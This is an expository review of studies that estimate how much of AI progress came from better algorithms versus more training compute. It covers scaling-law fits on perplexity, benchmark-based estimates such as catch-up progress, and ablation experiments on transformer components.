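Part of the remaining gain may come from distillation. Based on how fast OpenAI's "mini" models run, Epoch AI considers it plausible that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. If so, their low price depends on an expensive larger model whose cost is not included in that price. The price per token can also fall while the cost of an answer rises, if the newer model uses many more tokens.

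### Rules an analyst can set in advance

The choice of boundary can change a result severalfold, so an analyst should fix it before estimating any shares.

| Item | Rule | Usual error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers and synthetic data | State whether the total includes running and training the teacher. In an industry total, enter each teacher once. | Software efficiency too high |
| Data | Put the number of tokens under compute and their quality under software. Do not add a data gain to a residual that already includes it. | Algorithmic efficiency too high |
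| Post-training | Include its compute whenever the score comes from the finished model. | Software efficiency too high |
| Longer answers | Compare models at equal inference compute, or report that compute separately. | Training progress too high |
| Experiments | Keep research compute in a separate account. | Role of compute too low |
| Prices | Remove changes in hardware cost and markup before inferring efficiency. | Software efficiency too high when markups are steady or falling |

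## Estimates from the prediction loss of released models

Researchers often replace benchmarks, but they have reported language models' loss on the same few collections of text for many years. Ho and colleagues used this record to estimate how much of the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. Their data end before OpenAI released o1, so the results describe pretraining before reasoning models.

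### A method from image classification

The method originated in Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study of ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown had earlier measured how much less compute newer image classifiers needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, but the result of such a measurement depends heavily on the accuracy chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one formula to models of all accuracies, which *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes as in effect averaging over the possible accuracy targets. However, the fit needs a lot of data, and the assumed formula is unlikely to be exactly right.

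The formula in Erdil and Besiroglu predicts accuracy from two quantities, effective compute and effective data. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute is

constant + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute)

Waiting a year raises this by 0.159, as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, does. A year of better algorithms was therefore worth about 2.8 times as much compute, which means a doubling every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the formula to many random resamplings of their data (bootstrapping). The average doubling time was nine months, with a 95 percent interval from 3.6 to 25 months.

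In Shapley value calculations for pairs of well-known models, algorithms accounted for about 25 to 70 percent of the improvement, compute for 30 to 55 percent, and larger sets of training images for about 10 to 30 percent in pairs where the training set had grown. Algorithms accounted for 71 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, compute accounted for half of the improvement, and algorithms and data for a quarter each. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarizes the result as roughly 45 percent compute, 45 percent algorithms and 10 percent data.

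### Adding the calendar to the scaling law

Ho and colleagues collected language model results on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and on Penn Treebank. They found over 400 models in about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. About 231 models had the test perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training data size that the method needs. The team left out models that used distillation, compression or retrieval, since these probably scale differently, and used at most three models from any one paper in the main analysis.

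They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss and let the calendar year multiply both inputs:

L = A/(N × e^(pt))ᵃ + B/(D × e^(qt))ᵇ

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, N × e^(pt) is the effective number of parameters, and D × e^(qt) is the effective amount of data. Better methods raise these two quantities at the rates p and q, respectively. Compute is approximately 6ND, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate p + q, doubling it every ln 2/(p + q) years. The formula omits the irreducible loss E because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

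This formula, an augmented scaling law, was one of about 90 specifications that the team compared. Some let the rate of progress differ between the three sets of text. Others gave transformers and older architectures different exponents, or let the exponents change over time. The team chose among them by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting each specification to all the models except one, predicting the loss of the missing model, and repeating this for every model in the dataset. The version they preferred has separate constants A and B for each set of text but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It explained about 91 percent of the variance in the losses of the left-out models. Another specification predicted very slightly better, but it had two more parameters and a separate rate of progress for each set of text.

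In the fitted model, parameters have an exponent of 0.068 and a yearly effect of 0.004, so effective parameters grow at a rate of 0.004/0.068, or 0.06 a year. Data have an exponent of 0.040 and a yearly effect of 0.036, so effective data grow at a rate of 0.9 a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year, doubling about every 8.7 months. The median doubling time over bootstrapped fits was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that median, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3.

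Almost all of this progress appears as data efficiency, but the split between data efficiency and parameter efficiency is unreliable. Neither yearly effect is statistically significant on its own, and in the bootstrapped fits a high value for one usually came with a low value for the other. Only their combined effect is reasonably stable. Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters. It also could not tell whether data efficiency improved because algorithms learned more from the same text or because developers chose better text.

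Most of the alternative calculations gave similar answers. The doubling time was 8.8 months with an irreducible loss in the formula and 8.1 months when the team kept all the models from each paper and allowed for the similarity between them. The estimate changed more when they counted the tokens a model had seen, including repeated passes over the same text, instead of the size of its dataset. The median then fell to 3.5 months if they dropped models with an unknown number of passes, but rose to 9.1 months if they assumed one pass for those models.

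A simpler method in the same paper needs no scaling law. It takes a reference model and measures how quickly later models reached a similar loss with less compute. The compute required halved every 5.9 months with GPT-2 as the reference, but every 14.9 months with Megatron-LM, a larger model from the same period. The result again depends on the chosen target, though both figures are broadly consistent with the main estimate.

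### From a rate of progress to shares

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their rate of algorithmic progress over the nine years from 2014, when the earliest model with known training compute appeared, to 2023. They estimated that algorithmic progress over this period was equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute in large training runs grew by a factor of about a million, based on a doubling time of roughly six months. Algorithms therefore contributed 4.3 orders of magnitude and compute contributed 6, or 58 percent of the total. The paper describes compute's share as "slightly under two-thirds", which slightly overstates it.

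Small changes in the inputs move compute's share by several percentage points. Nine years of doubling every six months multiplies compute by 260,000 rather than a million, which makes its share 55 percent. The uncertainty in the rate of algorithmic progress matters much more. At the fast end of the 95 percent interval, the compute needed halved every 4.5 months, so algorithms gained 7.2 OOMs in nine years, and compute's share was 45 percent if compute grew by a factor of a million. At the slow end, it halved every 14.3 months, so algorithms gained 2.3 OOMs, and compute's share was 73 percent with the same compute growth. The interval therefore includes cases where algorithms contributed more than compute.

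No model in the dataset shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. Observing such a gain would require an early model trained with a very large amount of compute, and nobody trained one. Ho and colleagues warn that recent methods may bring little or no benefit in small runs, while some older methods may stop helping in large ones. The formula instead assumes that algorithmic progress is the same multiplier at every scale. Specifications with different or changing exponents predicted the missing losses nearly as well, so the data could not show whether this assumption is right. Gundlach and colleagues later tested the figure experimentally.

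The Shapley values divide up the fall in predicted perplexity from one model to another, instead of nine years of growth. They use each model's actual number of parameters and amount of training data. This table shows some of the pairs from the paper, with the two kinds of efficiency added together. The shares are percentages, and the first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.

| Older and newer model | Larger models | More data | Better algorithms |
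|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 13 | 47 | 41 |
| Recurrent network (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 48 | 30 | 22 |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79 | 0 | 21 |
| LSTM (2016) to Gopher (2021) | 63 | 22 | 15 |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 49 | 46 | 5 |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 56 | 31 | 13 |

Across all the pairs of models in the paper, scaling up models and data accounted for about 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. The algorithmic share is lowest between the transformer and GPT-2 because the formula estimates algorithmic progress only from how much time has passed. The two models came out less than a year apart, so the formula assigns GPT-2 only a few months of progress at the average rate, whatever its developers changed. It attributes the rest of the improvement to GPT-2's much larger model and dataset.

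The row from the LSTM to the transformer has the same limitation. The transformer replaced the recurrent design that had dominated language modeling, but the calculation gives the newer model only two years of average progress. The team estimated the architecture's own contribution by adding a separate term for transformers to the formula, and found a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 46. This is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of average progress. The estimate may be too low, because the team did not control for how much text each model could take into account, and transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts.

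The algorithmic share tended to fall over time, but this is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed. The team tested for a change in the rate at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was somewhat faster after each of these dates, but the difference was large only for 2017. They had too little data to detect a modest change. In *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), Besiroglu said the team's preferred explanation was a roughly constant rate of algorithmic progress combined with a large increase in compute.

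### Separating time from compute

The fit can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute only through models that used unusually much or little compute for their year, and the dataset contains few of them. If every model from 2016 had used 10¹⁸ FLOP and every model from 2020 had used 10²², the data would be equally consistent with all of the gain coming from compute and all of it coming from four years of better algorithms. When Ho and colleagues restricted the fit to models other than transformers, which left about half of the data, the 95 percent interval for the doubling time ran from minus 31 months to 35 months, where a negative value means that algorithms became worse over time.

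In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum discussion of the vision study, its researchers agreed that training the missing models, those with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year, would help substantially. But they pointed out that techniques for large models often do worse than older ones in small runs, partly because few people try to make methods work well at small scale. A test with small modern models would therefore exaggerate how much progress depends on compute and data.

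### Better developers and larger runs

The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the result in either direction. Some developers have better algorithms than others, and they can see this in small experiments before they decide how much compute and data to use. The size of a training run is then related to the quality of the algorithms, which affects the loss but is missing from the dataset.

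If developers with better algorithms also train on more data, both lower their models' loss, but the formula attributes the whole reduction to the extra data. The estimated scaling exponent is then too high. The rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly effect divided by this exponent, so the estimated rate is too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the errors are reversed. The first pattern is plausible because strong engineering teams tend to be good at both algorithms and large training runs. The second could occur if a developer with better methods can release the leading model after a modest run and has no reason to pay for a larger one.

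Whitfill used simulations to estimate the size of the error, taking the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true rate of algorithmic progress to 45 percent a year and gave each model a random advantage or disadvantage in quality. He then fitted a simplified version of the formula 1,000 times for each correlation he tested between quality and the logarithm of dataset size. The estimate was only 16.5 percent a year when the correlation was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was minus 0.5. He cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much the quality of algorithms varies, which he had to assume.

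He also gives a rough reason to think that the published rate is too high. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed, including those of Hoffmann and colleagues, found an exponent for data of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly effect divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss would have halved only about every six years. Algorithms would have contributed a factor of less than three between 2014 and 2023, and compute's share of the progress would have been 93 percent instead of 58 percent.

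This comparison is weak evidence, and Whitfill partly acknowledges this by saying that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One is that Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove, while Ho and colleagues' exponent describes the whole loss because their formula has no irreducible term. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5, of which 0.3 comes from limited data. With an exponent of 0.37, doubling the data lowers the 0.3 by 23 percent but the whole loss by less than 3 percent. A formula without an irreducible term would describe the same improvement with an exponent of 0.04. The yearly effect would shrink in the same proportion, so its ratio to the exponent, and therefore the estimated rate of progress, would barely change.

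Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding an irreducible-loss term left their exponents nearly unchanged. But the fitted term was almost exactly zero for WikiText-103, so the check does not show how a realistic irreducible loss would have changed the exponents. Their own explanation is that about 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Across much of that range, the curves of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes despite their very different exponents.

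The ninefold figure may therefore be wrong, but the more general objection still holds. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, accepted that the assumption of equal quality is clearly false and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thought efficiency probably improves severalfold each year, because studies with different data and formulas also find fast improvement. But most of those studies also rely on models that developers chose to train, so the same bias could affect all of them. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Researchers could also look for events that changed how much compute developers had without changing the quality of their methods.

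### The wider interval

The published uncertainty also grew. In a later version of the paper, for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Ho and colleagues reported that the preferred formula gave a doubling time of 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval from 3.3 to 11.3. Combining the main specifications gave a median of 7.5 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 22.5. The algorithmic shares in the table above moved by at most about three percentage points, but the shares for larger models and more data moved by up to eight. For one other pair, from the 2012 recurrent network to GPT-2, the algorithmic share rose by about eight points. Whitfill also found a bug in the code, though Epoch AI says fixing it did not change the numbers much.

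The abstract of the conference version rounds the result to a halving about every 8 months, and Ho and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of around 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI now reports the same range as a yearly factor of 3, with an interval from 1.5 to 64, but calls it a 95 percent interval. The upper end is very sensitive to rounding. A halving every 2 months means a factor of 64 a year, but a halving every 1.7 months, the figure before rounding, means a factor of about 130. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be skeptical of such fast rates.

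If algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to 64 a year, compute's share of the progress from 2014 to 2023 could be as high as 79 percent or as low as 27 percent. In the central estimate, compute contributed somewhat more than algorithms, but the method cannot rule out that algorithms contributed more.

### What the loss measured

Some of the measured progress may come from changes in how researchers tested their models. Average algorithmic progress lowered perplexity by about 10 percent a year. Dividing words into smaller pieces lowered perplexity by about 30 percent in one older model with an otherwise unchanged architecture. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data reduced perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, which equals nearly four years of average progress. Some of that reduction may come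 from training on text similar to the test.

Ho and colleagues expected most differences in how models were tested to add noise or cause a one-time shift around the time of GPT-2, and they judged the measured improvement too large for changes in testing to explain. They also estimated that models' growing ability to use more of the preceding text could have lowered the loss each year by 10 to 60 percent as much as algorithmic progress did. Whether this counts as algorithmic progress depends on the definition, since much of the ability came from more efficient ways of computing attention.

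The method also covers only pretraining. This hardly mattered in 2012, because language models did little more than predict text. By 2023 developers were fine-tuning models to follow instructions and solve problems, and these shares don't include the resulting progress.

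## Estimates from the benchmark scores of released models

Benchmark scores reflect some improvements that the loss does not, because developers test the finished model after post-training. But scores are harder to compare over time. Early models score close to zero on difficult tests and recent models score close to the maximum on easy ones, so no single benchmark works for the whole period. Studies from 2025 and 2026 dealt with this in different ways, and their central estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency range from about 3 to about 60.

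### One scale for many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places 179 models on one scale, using 1,324 of their scores on 38 benchmarks. Its researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, described each model by a single capability C and each benchmark by a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 a year.

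Some of that rise could come from developers training for the tests. To check, the team estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading companies report and from benchmarks they don't. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 higher, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The team then separated software from compute with a second formula:

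C = k ln F + b

In this estimate, k is how much capability extra compute adds when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a recipe. Only three such families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

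The weak point of this estimate is k, which comes from 12 models made by one company. Estimated from one family at a time, the yearly factor is 5 for Llama, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1 to 50. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Other calculations from the same data gave different answers. When the team estimated k from all models with known compute, whatever their recipe, the yearly factor fell to 2.7. This k is probably too high, because it includes some of the benefit of newer models' better recipes. A regression on compute and release date gave 20, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 40, but as in Ho and colleagues' fit, the effects of the two are hard to separate. The team also looked directly for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute.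 The median of these comparisons was about 10, and they ranged from 2 to 400.

The main fit also implies that better recipes would have raised capability by about 0.3 a year with no growth in compute, or about 54 percent of the total rise of 0.55 a year. This estimate is rough because the two trends use somewhat different sets of models. It is also very uncertain, because the team's range for recipes, 0.1 to 0.5 a year, puts their share anywhere between 18 and 91 percent. Some of that share may come from inference compute, because all the models that set capability records after October 2024 were reasoning models.

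### Catching up with earlier models

The simplest way to measure falling compute requirements is to list the models that reached a given score and track how the least compute used by any of them changed over time. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization.

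Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. Progress at the frontier is the extent to which better methods raise the best capability developers can reach with a given amount of compute. Anyone with release dates, scores and compute estimates can observe catch-up progress, but measuring progress at the frontier requires a guess about a training run that never happened, such as one with the methods of 2023 and the compute of 2025.

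The two rates would be equal if every new method saved the same proportion of compute at every level of capability. But developers who are catching up have an advantage because they know the target is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on text from the model they are trying to match.

Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he found the first model to reach it and then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in compute. At a threshold of 20, for example, the line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and passes through eight models, and compute falls by a factor of 8.6 a year.

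The median factor across the thresholds was 16. Scher also calculated a weighted average, giving more weight to the thresholds he trusted more and none to those of 50 and above. This average was 57, which he rounds to 60. Much of the difference between 16 and 57 comes from the threshold of 45, where six models released within seven months gave a factor of about 30,000 a year. Without that threshold, the weighted average would be about 25.

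Scher tested the result on two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The older one, with 72 billion parameters, took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, beat it with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction, or a factor of 46 a year. But the newer one is a reasoning model, and it produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. So part of the apparent saving in training compute was a shift to inference compute.

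He lists several other weaknesses. The method selects the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so any model whose compute Epoch AI underestimated is likely to set the trend. Errors in two compute estimates pushed an early version of his result to about 200 a year. The data include few weak models from before 2023, so GPT-4 is the first to pass the four lowest thresholds, although less capable models had probably passed some of them earlier with less compute. The compute estimates generally leave out post-training, which he believes used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of these models.

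One commenter objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still considered the method unreliable, because the factors ranged from 2 to 30,000 and changed with choices that should matter little. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks.

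Scher and the commenter ended up making fairly similar predictions. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall 20-fold over the following year, and the commenter predicted about 13-fold. Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Compute, release date and developer

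Mertens and colleagues used a single benchmark and a period of two and a half years. Their 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, all have scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They excluded reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute. Their regression is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and c is training compute. The term δ depends on the release period and measures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends on the developer and represents what the paper calls the developer's "secret sauce". The last term, ε, is the residual for the individual model.

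The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. The other terms can be expressed as the extra compute that would have had the same effect. For models released from July 2024 on, δ is 0.69 higher than for those released before October 2023, which is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5, times the compute. The middles of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is a factor of about 3.5 a year.

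The published coefficients show that this figure is less reliable than it looks. The middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, has a slightly higher δ than the last one, so the regression shows no shared progress after June 2024. The figure also depends on the sample. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same conversion gives a factor of 2.2, and the underlying coefficient is not statistically different from zero. The conversion gives a factor of 1.7 for the smaller half of those models and 51 for the larger half.

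The regression has the advantage of allowing some developers to be better than others, whereas Whitfill criticized the earlier work on loss for assuming that all were equally good. DeepSeek's models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and Microsoft's 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's lead may come partly from synthetic data, which its Phi models relied on, and the compute figures leave out the compute used to generate it. Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer and period, with the most efficient tenth getting at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. The developer term cannot correct for this variation, so the estimates would still be biased if companies put more compute behind their better recipes.

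#### The best models

To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. Compute explained 77 percent of the first model's whole score and 88 percent of the second's. Between the two models, the score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9 to this rise, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The leftover term was −1.3, so GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicted from its compute.

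OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The figure in the data, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is a very high estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that the largest runs up to 2025 had likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 had used a tenth of the compute listed in the data, compute's contribution would fall to 2.1, still over 80 percent of the improvement.

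The team also repeated the analysis without the models that depend on these estimates. The best late model was then DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2 percent, and compute contributed 1.5 of the 1.8 rise calculated from the two scores. However, the data list DeepSeek-V3's training compute as about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which comes from applying the formula 6ND to all 671 billion parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With the smaller number, the compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and contributes about 0.5, little more than a quarter of the improvement. Other mixture-of-experts models in the data may need the same correction, which would also change the fitted β.

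The finding that compute drives progress at the frontier therefore rests heavily on one model whose compute is unknown.

#### Smaller models

Mertens and colleagues looked below the frontier for the smallest model that scored at least 15 percent on MMLU-Pro. The compute needed fell 50-fold among major developers, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

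In the regression, shared progress accounts for a factor of 7.5 in the 50-fold fall, and the switch from Google to Nvidia accounts for another factor of about 10. These multiply to about 75 rather than 50 because Minitron also scored slightly higher. A large part of this catch-up progress is therefore a difference between two companies. The 50-fold figure also leaves out the compute used to train the larger Nvidia model from which Minitron was pruned and distilled.

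The team repeated the study with 785 models on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH collection. Shared progress was a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and the gap between the most and least efficient tenths of models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. At the frontier, compute's share of performance fell only slightly, from 75 to 73 percent.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also found faster progress in mathematics. For a given amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the limit that only the top 2 percent of models' scores exceed, then checked what proportion of models from the next period exceeded it. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the proportion hardly changed. On MATH Level 5, newer models exceeded the old limit more often than expected. Base models were close to the limit on MMLU-Pro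 but far below it in mathematics, so post-training probably explains much of the difference.

The later periods were only three months long, so the MMLU-Pro result is weak evidence that methods for a given amount of compute had stopped improving. If software efficiency triples every year, three months of progress is equivalent to 1.3 times the compute, a gain this test could easily miss.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

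In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, an earlier and easier version of MMLU-Pro. Ho converted the difference into compute using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. The gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by 2 to 5 each year, or by between 30 and several thousand over five years.

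Part of the gain comes from using fewer parameters per token. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token, while GPT-3 uses 175 billion. With the same compute, gpt-oss-20b could therefore train on nearly 50 times as many tokens.

The estimate could be too low because OpenAI's methods improved from one model to the next, so the relationship between compute and scores already includes some software progress. The same bias lowered the estimate from all models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The estimate could also be too high, because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and uses more inference compute than GPT-3.

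### Why the yearly rates differ

The table lists the main estimates as yearly factors. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, some are judgments, and some are just the lowest and highest results.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss in pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models at the frontier of capability | 6 | 1–50 |
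| The same | Models with the most efficient recipes | 9 | 3–40 |
| The same | Cheaper models of similar capability | 10 | 2–400 |
| The same | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each score, median | 16 | 2–30,000 |
| The same | Cheapest model at each score, weighted | 57 | 2–30,000 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.5 | none given |
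| Epoch AI | GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2–5 | none given |
| Epoch AI | Overall judgment | 10 | 2–50 |

The highest figures come mainly from studies of catch-up progress. These studies follow the model that used the least compute at each performance level, which usually comes from an unusually efficient developer or has had its compute underestimated. They also often start from an unusually wasteful model, because the first developer to reach a level has little reason to save compute. The same data from Mertens and colleagues give 7.5 for shared progress and 50 for the lowest-compute model.

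Distilled models add to the difference. Scher included them on purpose because developers who are catching up train on the outputs of stronger models, which developers at the frontier cannot do. However, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, including distilled models changed the main estimate only from 6 to 5. The team often could not tell which models were distilled, so its samples with and without them may have differed less than intended.

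Most of these estimates leave out post-training compute, and the omission raises them by an unknown amount. Epoch AI's overall figure of 10 is meant to include post-training compute, but it is a judgment rather than a calculated result.

The rest is probably due to a lack of data. The slope in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from 12 models, and most of Scher's lines are fitted to only five to eight. Companies know how much compute they used, so they could make better estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the rate was about 4x a year.

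Prices give a separate check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an analysis in which the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, fell by a factor of 3.2 a year (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8). This figure is for models with public weights and excludes the effect of cheaper hardware. The paper notes that it is close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for pretraining. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because prices mainly reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it.

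Which rate to use depends on the question. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a range of 3 to 60 when it warns that developers will need less and less compute to train dangerous models. The high figures belong in that range because the warning is about catch-up progress, but they don't belong in a calculation of how much compute contributed to the best models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If software gains are threefold to tenfold a year, compute's share of progress would be 59 percent at the low end of that range and 41 percent at the high end. Using Scher's 57 would lower it to 28 percent, but that would combine frontier compute growth with the speed at which cheaper models catch up.

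## Experiments that remove or swap one component

Released models differ in many ways, so studies of them have to infer how good a developer's methods were. Researchers can isolate one method by training two models that differ only in that method and measuring how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on the best-known improvements from 2012 to 2023 to learn which ones could have produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for this period.

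### Undoing one improvement at a time

The team started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and mostly current components, and replaced one component at a time with an older alternative. They tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for every version, then compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached. This is an easy target because it corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, meaning the models were as uncertain about the next token as if 200 tokens were equally likely.

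Normalization rescales the numbers inside the model to keep training stable. Positional encoding gives the model the order of the tokens. The activation function is a simple nonlinear step in each layer. The schedule varies the learning rate during training.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of normalization | after each step | before each step | 1.87 |
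| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Positional encoding | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | inverse square root | cosine | under 1.05 |

No single change helped as much as doubling compute. Some of these components also have benefits that the measure doesn't capture. Better normalization, for example, makes large training runs less likely to fail.

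The team then reverted four components together (the activation function, normalization, positional encoding and schedule) to build what they call a retro transformer. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. This shortfall also explains why the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold rather than the predicted 21.7-fold, since that prediction multiplies 3.55 by a gain of about 6 for the switch from the LSTM to the retro transformer.

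Gundlach and colleagues suggest that old parts fit badly into new designs. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car was designed for a different engine. Removing one component from a modern transformer may likewise hurt performance more than adding it originally helped.

Multiplying the results of separate ablations overstates the combined gain, but it's unclear from these experiments by how much. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves that the team fitted to runs of at least 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the modern transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with only about 10¹⁵. When the team compared individual training runs instead, the four changes together gave a gain of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

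### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The team multiplied 7.9 by rough estimates from other studies for the methods they could not test: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The result, about 76, was still 290 times smaller than 22,000. One possible explanation was that some methods save more compute in larger runs, which an ablation at one small size cannot show.

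To test this, they trained modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each type they fitted the formula

L − 1.9 = A/Cᵃ

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss. The exponent a describes how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The first two are close, so the components in the table seem to give about the same gain at every scale. LSTMs improve more slowly as compute grows.

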